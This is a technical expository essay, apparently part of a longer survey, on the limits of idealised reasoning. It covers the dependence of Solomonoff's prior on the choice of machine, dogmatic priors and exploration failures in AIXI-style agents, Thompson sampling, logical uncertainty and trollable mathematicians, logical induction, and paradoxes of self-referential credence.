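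The constant c does not depend on x, so it matters less and less as the data grow. But it is an exponent in the second inequality. If both translators are 100 bits long, the theorem allows one prior to give a string $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times the probability that the other gives it. The two predictors' total log loss can then differ by 100 bits, and the theorem doesn't limit how late in the sequence those bits of loss can occur.

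Suppose, for example, that an endless run of 0s has a short program on U. Build V so that half of all random inputs make it print a million 0s and then only 1s, a quarter make it print two million 0s and then only 1s, and so on for a hundred steps. The remaining $2^{-100}$ of inputs make V run U. Let the data be all 0s. After a million of them, $M_V$ gives a probability of about 1/2 to a 1. The next 0 refutes the first hypothesis, and $M_V$ goes back to predicting 0s with near certainty until it reaches two million, where the same thing happens. It loses about one bit each time, and agrees with $M_U$ only after a hundred million 0s. We could replace the million by any other number.

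*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) connects this with Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". An emerald is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. The emeralds observed so far fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Preferring the simpler hypothesis does not always favor the first, because on a machine with suitably unnatural basic operations, the second has the shorter program.

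If a computable source generates the data, then with probability 1 the predictions of two universal priors converge to the source's probabilities, and so to each other. On every sequence, their average losses per bit also converge to each other, because a total difference of 100 bits over n predictions is only 100/n per prediction. But Sterkenburg notes in his 2026 chapter that for any two universal predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree. All of these results require us to choose the machines before we see the data. Otherwise, we could design a machine that prints the data, however irregular, after reading a single bit.

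In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify a natural choice of machine by letting machines simulate one another at random, with shorter simulation programs more likely, and looking for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on a machine as a serious flaw but later accepted the choice of machine as a subjective element that expresses prior information.

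### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior usually answer the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that universal priors agree in the long run. They usually answer the complaint that nobody can compute the prior by saying that we can approximate it. Neth argues that they can't use both replies, because the computable approximations need not agree in the long run.

By Putnam's diagonal argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence, and two approximations may give zero to different sequences. Laplace's rule, for instance, never learns 0101..., while a predictor that puts half its prior weight on that sequence soon predicts every bit with near certainty. Any computable predictor, including these two, can count as an approximation to M.

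More data will not reconcile these two predictors. As 0101... continues, the probability that the pattern will last forever approaches 1 under one predictor and stays at zero under the other. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that whenever one prior assigns positive probability to an event that another assigns probability zero, the first must also assign positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

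If we admit only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, all of them will rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and a universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. A defender might instead say that the agent's real beliefs are M's probabilities, and that the agent uses the approximations only to report them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold beliefs that no computation could produce.

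The dilemma undermines the claim that a working system becomes objective by approximating M. It isn't a problem for subjective Bayesians, who never expected all reasonable priors to agree.

### Does simplicity do any work?

Some writers value Solomonoff's prior because it seems to justify Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They argue that universal predictors favour continuations that make the data more compressible, and converge to the truth whenever the source is computable. So, they conclude, a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

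Sterkenburg uses a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter to reject this argument. They showed that the predictors we get by feeding coin flips to universal machines are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with weights that are also lower semicomputable. Choosing a machine is therefore the same as choosing weights. The proof of convergence requires only that the true source have positive weight.

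Suppose we swap the weights of a 20-bit program and a 500-bit program. The new mixture gives more weight to the complicated program than to the simple one, but it still dominates every hypothesis in the class and converges on every computable source. Domination guarantees this convergence, and a mixture over any other countable class likewise converges on the sources in that class. On Sterkenburg's reading, the argument for Occam's razor shows only that a predictor that assumes a computable source will succeed if the source is computable.

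The best defence of simplicity concerns how fast the agent learns. The bound on excess log loss depends on a hypothesis's weight, so our exchange raises the bound for the 20-bit program from 20 bits to 500. The weights also sum to at most 1, so no more than 1,024 hypotheses can have a weight of $2^{-10}$ or above, and the average weight of any $2^{500}$ hypotheses is at most $2^{-500}$. A prior can favour a few complicated hypotheses, but there are too many for it to favour them in general, so any prior over an infinite hypothesis class must follow some form of Occam's razor.

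Sterkenburg would say that this makes Occam's razor empty. Every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length and so favours simplicity in some sense, which means the advice to favour simplicity rules out none of them. To get guidance from the razor, we need a reason to think that the world is simple in one particular language.

Mingard and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this kind. They chose the parameters of neural networks at random and looked at which Boolean functions (rules that turn a string of bits into a yes or a no) the networks computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they measured with a standard compression algorithm. If real data tend to be simple in the same sense, that would help explain why trained networks generalise well. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but sees it as evidence about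 one particular bias, and doubts that Solomonoff's theory adds to the explanation. That seems right, but simplicity still helps explain why a predictor learns soon enough to be useful. Domination explains only why it learns eventually, and the speed depends on how well its language matches the world.

### The dogmatic prior

No invariance theorem limits how much the choice of universal prior can change an agent's actions. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for almost any policy, however foolish, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it as long as the policy yields a little reward. They call such a prior dogmatic.

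Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π after a history h, written $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, is its expected discounted future reward under the mixture ξ, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 as well. The following construction uses the slightly simpler weights of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* and starts with any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and a small positive number ε.

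1. Define an environment ν that produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ while the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν pays 0 forever. Because π is computable, ν belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class.
2. Form the new mixture $\xi'=(1-\varepsilon)\,\nu+\varepsilon\,\xi$. It still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it is universal.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule therefore never changes their weights, which stay at 1−ε and ε.
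4. Continuing with π has the same value under ν as under ξ, so its value under ξ′ is also $V^\pi_\xi(h)$.
5. Any other action is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε under ξ′.

As long as $V^\pi_\xi(h)>\varepsilon$, the action that π recommends is the only optimal one.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent has two levers. The policy π always pulls the left lever, which has an expected reward of 0.3 per step under ξ. Even if ξ gave probability 1 to the right lever always yielding a reward of 1, the agent would value pulling it at 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. So it pulls the left lever, gets about 0.3 as it expected, and learns nothing about the right one. It can switch only if the value of staying with the left lever falls to 0.01 or less, for instance because that lever stops yielding rewards. If the right lever's expected reward under ξ were only 0.6, this threshold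 would be 0.006.

The machine behind this prior is close to the original one by the usual standard, because a translator of $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ bits, 7 in this example, lets it run the original machine's programs. A predictor that switched to the dogmatic machine would lose at most 7 extra bits over all time, but the agent loses 0.7 of reward at every step if the right lever really gives a reward of 1. The translator in the other direction is also short when π and ε have short descriptions, so a ban on long translators would not exclude dogmas that are easy to state. Leike and Hutter add that such a ban would only move the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

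AIXI's predictions about what it does see are sound, and its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. But it may never learn the value of the policies it doesn't follow.

The result is stronger for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. There are finitely many histories of that length, and ξ gives π a positive value after each of them, because some environments consistent with the history still give a reward later. We can choose an ε smaller than all of these values. The agent then never deviates from π, which is its only optimal policy for its whole lifetime. This works even if π is uncomputable, since a finite table can hold everything π does in m steps. So for such an agent, every policy is optimal under some universal prior.

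Leike and Hutter also construct a single prior under which all policies are equally good for m steps. When there are two possible actions, the prior's machine first reads m random bits and reverses the agent's k-th action if the k-th bit is 1. The environment therefore receives a random string of m actions, and the agent's choices make no difference.

This removes most of AIXI's claim to optimality. AIXI gets the top score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure only if the agent and the measure use the same machine. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure, and for some choices of machine, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI is still Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy. For any two policies that act differently after some history, some computable environment reproduces that history and then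 gives reward 1 forever for the first policy's action and 0 forever for the second's.

### Why Bayes-optimal agents stop exploring

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but choosing a more sensible one doesn't avoid the trouble. Laurent Orseau proved that for every universal prior there is a computable environment in which the Bayes-optimal agent forever gets less reward than it could. He called this the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that looking for a better one isn't worthwhile.

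*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a short proof using an environment μ with two actions. Action β always gives a reward of 1/2. Action α begins a stretch of zero rewards, which lasts longer the later the agent tries it. If the agent begins a stretch at step t, its value from then on is at most 1/t. If the agent tried α infinitely often, then whenever it chose α late enough, it would expect a value close to zero, because its estimates of its own policy's value converge to the true values.

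But μ is deterministic and always fits the data, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight, w(μ). Since β would earn 1/2 in μ, the agent's best plan is always worth at least w(μ)/2 by its own estimate. If w(μ) is 0.1, this minimum is 0.05. The agent maximises expected reward, so it can't keep choosing an action it values at, say, 0.02. It must stop trying α after some step $t_0$.

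A second environment behaves like μ up to step $t_0$, after which α always gives a reward of 1. The agent sees exactly what it would see in μ, so it keeps choosing β and receiving 1/2.

Judged by its own prior, the agent is making no mistake. Exploring gives up reward now, and discounting shrinks whatever the agent might gain later. It therefore has to start exploiting what it knows before it has learned much, so the biases in its prior persist. This doesn't happen in some narrower classes of environments. If the environment has finitely many states and the agent can always get back to any of them, a Bayes-optimal agent whose planning horizon keeps growing eventually acts optimally.

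### Thompson sampling and irreversible traps

An agent can explore more by sometimes acting on hypotheses it considers unlikely, as Thompson sampling does when it draws one from the posterior. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study a version in which the agent draws an environment, follows the optimal policy for it for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction of the remaining discounted reward. The agent needs to commit for that long because some rewards appear only after a long series of correct actions.

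In the two-lever example, the agent might consider only two environments. The left lever gives a reward of 0.3 in both. In the first, which has weight 0.99, pulling the right lever ends all reward forever. In the second, which has weight 0.01, the right lever always gives 1. A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the left lever forever. A Thompson sampler samples the second environment about once in a hundred draws and then pulls the right lever. The chance that it does so within 500 draws is over 99 per cent. If the lever gives 1, that single reward refutes the first environment, and the agent receives 1 from then on.

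Leike and colleagues prove that something similar happens in any countable class that contains the true environment μ. Let $V^*_\mu$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the agent's current history, and $V^{T}_\mu$ the value that the Thompson sampler achieves. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*_\mu-V^{T}_\mu\bigr]\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

Intuitively, the posterior weight of μ does not shrink to zero, so the agent continues to have a reasonable chance of drawing an environment whose policy works well in μ. An environment that predicts too much reward loses credibility when the agent follows its policy and earns less. One that predicts too little can remain credible while the agent follows its policy, but it loses credibility when the agent draws a better policy and earns more than that environment predicted. When rewards are random, bad luck can look like evidence, so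 the full proof uses a different argument.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large. It also applies only to the average over possible histories, so the shortfall may not disappear in every history.

A more serious limitation is that $V^*_\mu$ measures the best value achievable from the agent's current situation, even if the agent's own earlier actions have put higher rewards out of reach. Suppose the first environment in the lever example is the true one. The Thompson sampler will almost certainly pull the right lever at some point and lose all future reward. From then on it achieves 0, which is also the best achievable value, so it is optimal by the theorem's standard. The agent that never pulled the right lever would still be earning 0.3 per step.

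Regret does include this loss, because it compares the agent with a policy that was right from the start. Leike and colleagues prove that the Thompson sampler's regret grows more slowly than time if the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets some minor conditions. Some assumption about recovery is necessary, because in Hutter's example of heaven and hell every policy has linear regret in at least one of the two environments.

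Another remedy is Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds periods of deliberate exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. If the agent's horizon does not grow too fast, its average shortfall over time converges to zero for any universal machine. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. They also point out that an agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap, where acting optimally is easy because its actions no longer matter. They leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

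## Reasoning about mathematical facts

The agents described so far may be uncertain about which program generates their data, but never about what a given program will print. People, by contrast, often know which program a machine runs but are unsure of its output because they haven't had time to work it out. This is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a machine that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. More thinking can settle that question without any new observation, but Bayes' rule doesn't cover how thinking should change a credence.

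### Why coherence requires logical omniscience

If A implies B, a coherent agent is at least as confident of B as of A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, and everything implies a theorem, including "1 + 1 = 2". So the agent must be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, its negation is a theorem, so the agent's credence in φ must be 0. Either way, it is incoherent to assign φ a probability of 10%, although that is the sensible answer for anyone who hasn't computed the digit. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem as early as 1950.

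A bookmaker who has computed the digit can profit from an agent with credence 0.1. If the digit is a 7, he pays her 10 dollars for a ticket that obliges her to pay 100 if φ is true, and she loses 90 dollars. If it isn't, he sells her a ticket that pays 100 dollars if φ is true, and she loses the 10 dollars she paid for it. This is a Dutch book because the digit could not have been different, so the agent loses in every possible world. Someone who has seen a coin land can also win money from people who haven't, but that isn't a Dutch book, because the coin could have landed the other way. Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't. To be safe from all Dutch books, the agent has to know every logical fact.

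The philosopher Ian Hacking and others proposed a looser rule, under which the agent must respect an implication only after someone has proved it. This rule permits a credence of 10 per cent in φ, but it also permits 95 per cent, because it gives no guidance about what to believe before there is a proof.

### No computable agent is coherent about arithmetic

Even in principle, no program can meet the strict standard. Take Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Coherence with these axioms requires credence 1 in every theorem and credence 0 in every sentence that the axioms refute. Suppose a program could calculate such credences. By checking whether a close estimate is above 1/2, we would get a program S that always halts, outputs "yes" for every theorem and outputs "no" for every refutable sentence. (It may output either for sentences that the axioms leave undecided.)

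A diagonal argument much like Putnam's rules this out. If S existed, we could write a program D that runs S on the sentence "D prints 0" and then does the opposite, printing 1 after a "yes" and 0 after a "no". Peano arithmetic can verify the output of any program that halts. If S outputs "yes", D prints 1, so the sentence is refutable and S should have output "no". If S outputs "no", D prints 0, so the sentence is a theorem and S should have output "yes". Because S therefore cannot exist, logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences recursively inseparable.

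Limit-computable credences can be coherent, but they cannot meet some further reasonable demands. Haim Gaifman asked that an agent's credence in a universal claim approach 1 as it sees more and more instances, up to all of them. Suppose an agent meets this condition exactly and knows every simple numerical fact. Its credence in "every x has property F" is then 1 if every instance has credence 1, and 0 if some instance has credence 0. Applying this one quantifier at a time gives credence 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so no finite tower of halting oracles is enough to compute this agent's credences.

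*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that various natural proposals for an inductive logic lead to probabilities that are undefinable in this sense. The most natural way to weaken the assumptions makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

An agent's beliefs about mathematics can therefore be coherent or computable, but not both. Computable beliefs seem better for an agent with limited time. It could start with credences that respect only Boolean algebra and condition on each theorem as someone proves it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that the realizability problem then returns. A hypothesis here is a complete assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences, and any computable prior gives probability zero to the set of assignments that make every theorem true. The agent's hypothesis class contains no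 correct hypothesis, and more proofs need not improve its beliefs.

### Old evidence and the paradox of ignorance

Logical omniscience also conflicts with how scientists treat evidence. Astronomers had long known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein showed that general relativity explained it, and physicists counted this as strong support for the theory. But a Bayesian who already gives the observation e a probability of 1 must have P(e | h) = 1 for every hypothesis h with positive probability. Bayes' rule then gives P(h | e) = P(h), so the old observation can't support the new theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980.

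The ideal agent avoids the problem because it never thinks of a new theory. General relativity was in its hypothesis class from the beginning and gained credence when the anomaly appeared. A scientist has to invent the theory and then work out what it implies. Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey suspected in 1983 that a solution to logical omniscience would help with this problem. On this approach, a physicist becomes more confident in the theory after discovering that it implies the observation, which a logically omniscient agent cannot discover because it already knows what every theory implies.

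*Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* discusses a related puzzle, the paradox of ignorance, described by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Two agents want to know whether every whole number has some property. Suppose that both start with a credence of 1/2 that it does, and that if the generalisation is false, each number has the property with probability 1/2. The weak agent asks about the numbers 1 to 10 and learns that all ten have it. Each answer doubles the odds, so the odds in favour of the generalisation are now 1,024 to 1. The strong agent could work out those ten cases itself and was already certain of them, so the answers leave its credence at 1/2. To become as confident as the weak agent, it needs answers about larger numbers, which are harder to get.

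The post defends the strong agent by suggesting that the agent may know other reasons why the first ten numbers have the property, in which case it has less need of the generalisation to explain them. A commenter accepts this if the reasons share something that applies only to small numbers. But the commenter seems right that if there are ten unrelated reasons, it is still a surprising coincidence that all ten numbers have the property, and the strong agent should become more confident of the generalisation.

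The same commenter notes that if we built the strong agent by conditioning the weak one on the ten cases, its credence would start at odds of 1,024 to 1. For it to start at 1/2, we must also have weakened the connection it sees between the cases and the generalisation. So the example shows that a prior can be more accurate about particular cases and yet lead to worse beliefs later, but not that knowledge as such is harmful. The post also proposes scoring each fact by its Shapley value, the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the agent could have learned the facts. This would give the ten cases some credit, since in some orders the agent learns them before the reasons for them.

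### Trolling a Bayesian mathematician

Let us return to the agent that starts with computable credences and conditions on theorems. Suppose it gives a sentence φ credence 1/2, and also gives 1/2 to another sentence ψ, which it regards as independent of φ. It has four equally likely cases to consider. Someone now proves "φ implies ψ". This removes the case in which φ is true and ψ is false, so φ is true in only one of the three remaining cases and its credence falls to 1/3. Similar theorems about fresh sentences halve the odds each time, and theorems of the form "not-φ implies χ" double them:

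| Theorem the agent sees | Odds of φ | Credence in φ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
| φ implies ψ₁ | 1 to 2 | 1/3 |
| φ implies ψ₂ | 1 to 4 | 1/5 |
| φ implies ψ₃ | 1 to 8 | 1/9 |
| not-φ implies χ₁ | 1 to 4 | 1/5 |
| not-φ implies χ₂ | 1 to 2 | 1/3 |

Each such update is reasonable on its own. For example, the axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original (the Banach–Tarski theorem). Learning this may well make someone doubt the axiom.

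Demski proved in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that an adversary can always find theorems that push the agent's credence in φ up or down as he likes, so he can make it swing forever while telling only the truth. To lower it, he needs a theorem t to which the agent gives a credence of about 1/2 or less, conditional on φ. Such a theorem must exist, because if every theorem had a conditional credence clearly above 1/2, every refutable sentence would have a conditional credence clearly below 1/2, and we could use the agent's credences to build the impossible program S. So the adversary lists theorems and computes the agent's conditional credence in each until he finds a suitable t. Since t is a theorem, "φ implies t" is also a theorem, and he shows the agent only that implication. To raise the agent's credence in φ, he does the same with not-φ.

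The trick depends on showing the agent the weaker statement. In the example, a proof of ψ₁ would cancel the effect of "φ implies ψ₁", because the implication adds nothing once ψ₁ is certain. The adversary withholds that proof, or delays it until the damage is done.

The simple version of the result, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that the agent's credences are computable and obey Boolean algebra, that it gives no theorem credence 0, and that it updates by conditioning on the theorems it sees. The result applies to any φ with a credence strictly between 0 and 1. If the axioms prove or refute φ, the swings eventually end when the agent sees the proof or refutation, but until then it may be almost certain of the wrong answer. If the axioms do neither, the swings can continue forever.

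A real mathematician is unlikely to meet such an adversary. Demski worries more about agents that troll themselves by looking for proofs in an unfortunate order. He adds in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* that trolling seems fairly easy, since the adversary doesn't have to halve the odds at every step. If each theorem cut the odds by only 10%, 22 theorems would cut them by about 90%.

One suggestion was that the agent should consider who is choosing the theorems. If you know that someone is showing you only the blue balls from a pit, you don't conclude that most of the balls are blue. Demski hadn't found a good way to model this. He had tried letting the agent condition on t being provable instead of on t itself, but the agent was still trollable. He wanted Bayesian updates because he thought an agent should respond to a proof the way its earlier self would have endorsed. An agent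 with a different rule might want to rewrite itself to use Bayes' rule, even though this would make it easier to troll. He had built a coherence condition on this argument, but in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he called the condition highly questionable.

### The untrollable prior

Sam Eisenstat found a Bayesian solution, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The agent assumes that a random process reveals truths by drawing sentences from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence a positive weight. The process skips any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by Boolean algebra alone. The agent's credence in φ is the probability that φ eventually appears in the sequence. If t is the tenth sentence proved, the agent conditions on "the tenth sentence is t", which is more specific than "t is true".

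A proof of "φ implies ψ" can still lower the credence in φ, because φ is now ruled out if not-ψ appears first. But φ itself could be the very next sentence, with a probability of at least μ(φ), and so could not-φ. As long as the revealed sentences settle neither,

$$\mu(\varphi)\;\le\;P(\varphi)\;\le\;1-\mu(\neg\varphi).$$

If both weights are 0.01, no series of proofs can push the credence below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent.

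The credences also converge, whatever the order of the proofs. For any φ, we can choose a large finite set of sentences that will never be settled, such that the imagined sequence will almost certainly reach φ or not-φ before it reaches any unsettled sentence outside the set. The set contains only finitely many logical relations, so all those that will ever be discovered are discovered after finitely many proofs. Later theorems have almost no effect on φ. The final credences depend only on which sentences are proved, not on their order, and are fully coherent if every theorem is eventually proved. A program can compute the credences at each stage to any desired accuracy.

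The bounds give most sentences little protection. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that the weights sum to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given threshold. For example, at most 100 can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For nearly all other sentences, the bounds allow the agent's probability to swing between less than 1 per cent and more than 99 per cent. The agent also expects the next theorem to be a random draw from μ, however selectively someone has chosen the theorems so far. Eisenstat's prior proves that Bayesian updating on mathematics can converge, but it wasn't designed to make good guesses about unproved statements.

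### Logical induction

Human mathematicians make such guesses even though they are not immune to every Dutch book. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that perhaps we should protect the agent only from bets that someone could find by a quick calculation. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, turns this idea into a formal criterion.

The agent's credences are prices in a market. A share in φ is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ is its price on day n. A slow theorem prover, called the deductive process, publishes a growing list of theorems, and $D_n$ is the list on day n. Traders see the prices and place orders. A trader is efficient if a program can write out its orders for day n in time that grows no faster than some power of n.

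We value a portfolio in every world W that $D_n$ has not yet ruled out by Boolean algebra. We can't wait for every share to pay out, because the axioms leave some sentences undecided forever. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares in φ at 20 cents each and 10 in ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of 5 dollars. If the theorem prover then proves "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world, even if it never proves either sentence alone.

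A trader T with orders $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ exploits the market if the set of its possible net worths,

$$\Bigl\{\,W\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr)\;:\; n\ge 1,\; W \text{ consistent with } D_n\Bigr\},$$

is bounded below but not above. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and can gain without limit. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor. The bookmaker who knew a digit of π doesn't exploit the agent in this sense, because he wins at most 90 dollars. To exploit it, he would need an efficient method of finding such bets again and again.

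Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm lists all the efficient traders, limits each one's losses to a fixed budget and combines them into one trading firm. The k-th trader with a budget of b dollars gets weight $2^{-k-b}$, much as a mixture weights its hypotheses. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can gain only a tiny amount. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm would exploit it too, and the algorithm prevents that.

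### What a logical inductor learns

The proof of each guarantee describes a trader who would get rich if the guarantee failed. For example, the price of each sentence converges because, if the price of φ kept moving between 1/9 and 1/2, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 11 cents and sell it at 50 cents, gaining 39 cents each time. Convergence rules out permanent trolling. Demski's theorem doesn't apply because a logical inductor does not update by conditioning on theorems. In the limit, its prices are also coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence.

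Many simpler procedures converge to coherent beliefs. A logical inductor also learns patterns well before the theorem prover confirms them. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a series of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long their proofs are. Then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)=1.$$

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For large enough n, the market is almost certain by day n that the program's output on input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take until day $2^n$. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying shares in this prediction at a discount and profit when they pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who comes to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

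The market's prices also come to reflect how such statements are related. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to about $1 long before anyone knows which is true. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as the digit's position gets further out. The price of each particular claim still goes to $0 or $1 once someone computes the digit.

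For a sentence φ that the axioms don't refute, the final price is at least $C\cdot 2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$, where C is a fixed positive constant and κ(φ) is the length of the shortest program that prints φ. This bound resembles Solomonoff's weights. If we add symbols for an unknown sequence of bits to the language, the final prices for those bits dominate Solomonoff's M, but M does not dominate them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that this kind of induction requires "enough time to think". The prices on any given day are computable, so Putnam's argument still applies to them.

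A logical inductor does not meet Gaifman's demand about universal claims. If a generalisation is true but unprovable, the inductor may give each new instance a probability close to 1, but its probability for the generalisation stays below 1 forever. Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can approach beliefs that satisfy Gaifman's demand and a weak form of coherence while avoiding certainty about sentences that the axioms leave open.

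### Limits and later work

All these guarantees hold only in the long run. If we set every price to zero on day 23, the market is still a logical inductor, because the criterion allows any finite number of bad days. It therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any given day.

No program can compute how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 1. Suppose one could compute, for each φ and each margin ε, a deadline after which the price of φ must be above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and one for a margin ε such that the price is still at or below 1 − ε after the deadline. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. One of the searches would therefore always finish, but no program can decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic.

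A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions, so it isn't an agent. It also can't direct its effort towards the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and they leave it unclear how well it handles old evidence.

A commenter on the MIRI post *Embedded World-Models* objects to logical induction much as Sterkenburg objects to approximating Solomonoff's prior. The commenter argues that the algorithm competes with all efficient traders but is not itself efficient, so it doesn't show how to build a good program that we could run. Another commenter replied that searching every line of play to the end of a chess game is equally impractical, but searching a few moves ahead and estimating the resulting positions works well. The first commenter answered that the ideal doesn't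 explain why one shortened search works better than another. Even if that is right, logical induction shows that one can learn mathematical patterns ahead of proof without being logically omniscient.

Later work has mostly kept the market and examined what its bets mean. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. It notes that a simpler market, which pays only when someone proves a sentence, would estimate whether the sentence is provable, not whether it is true. If the axioms leave a sentence undecided, shares in it and in its negation would both be worthless. Valuing portfolios across all worlds not yet ruled out avoids this, and the prices of the two shares can add up to 1.

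*Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. It introduces the method after discussing agents that decide whether to cooperate by searching for a proof within a fixed limit. Such an agent either finds a proof or doesn't, whereas a logical inductor could assign the statement a probability between 0 and 1.

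## Beliefs about one's own beliefs

An agent that can reason about arithmetic can reason about programs, and so about a mathematical description of its own credences. But for some sentences, an agent that knows its own credence exactly can't be coherent. This is true even of an ideal agent, which knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

### A sentence about its own credence

Let B be the sentence "My credence in B is below 1/2". Suppose the agent is introspective, meaning it is certain of every true statement about its own credences. Let c be its credence in B.

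1. If c is below 1/2, the agent is certain that its credence in B is below 1/2. But that is just what B states, so the agent is certain of B, and c is 1.
2. If c is 1/2 or more, the agent is certain that its credence in B is not below 1/2. That is the negation of B, so c is 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no value of c is possible. The argument resembles the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true".

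The proof assumes that the agent is coherent and introspective and that its language can express B, though the proof doesn't need full coherence. Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, gives a version with a threshold of 0.9 and points out that the credences in a sentence and its negation only have to add up to at most 1. Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival to Bayesianism that lets them add up to less than 1, therefore has the same problem.

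To drop the assumption about language, we could arrange languages in a hierarchy, so that each can describe only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. Or we could treat "the probability that" as an operator, which attaches to a sentence as "not" does. Campbell-Moore (2016) objects in *Self-Referential Probability* that neither kind of language can easily express "Artemisa is certain that Chris is unsure about something", because this refers to all of Chris's beliefs at once. We can express it if we number the sentences and treat credence as a function of those numbers. But then the diagonal lemma, a standard result of logic, gives us a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that its own credence is below 1/2.

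Self-reference can also arise by accident. In one of Campbell-Moore's examples, a candidate called Smith announces that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today. Smith will win the election, though he doesn't know it, so his remark is partly about itself. Under a ban on self-reference, whether the remark is meaningful would depend on the election result.

The problem also arises with ordinary sentences. Campbell-Moore adapts a case from the philosopher Hilary Greaves in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will get the promotion is below 1/2. If Alice knows this, "I will get the promotion" behaves just like B. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational Alice would never come to believe this about her boss, because a rational agent never learns that its own opinions are a guide to what is false. Campbell-Moore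 replies that this can't help with B, because the corresponding equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic.

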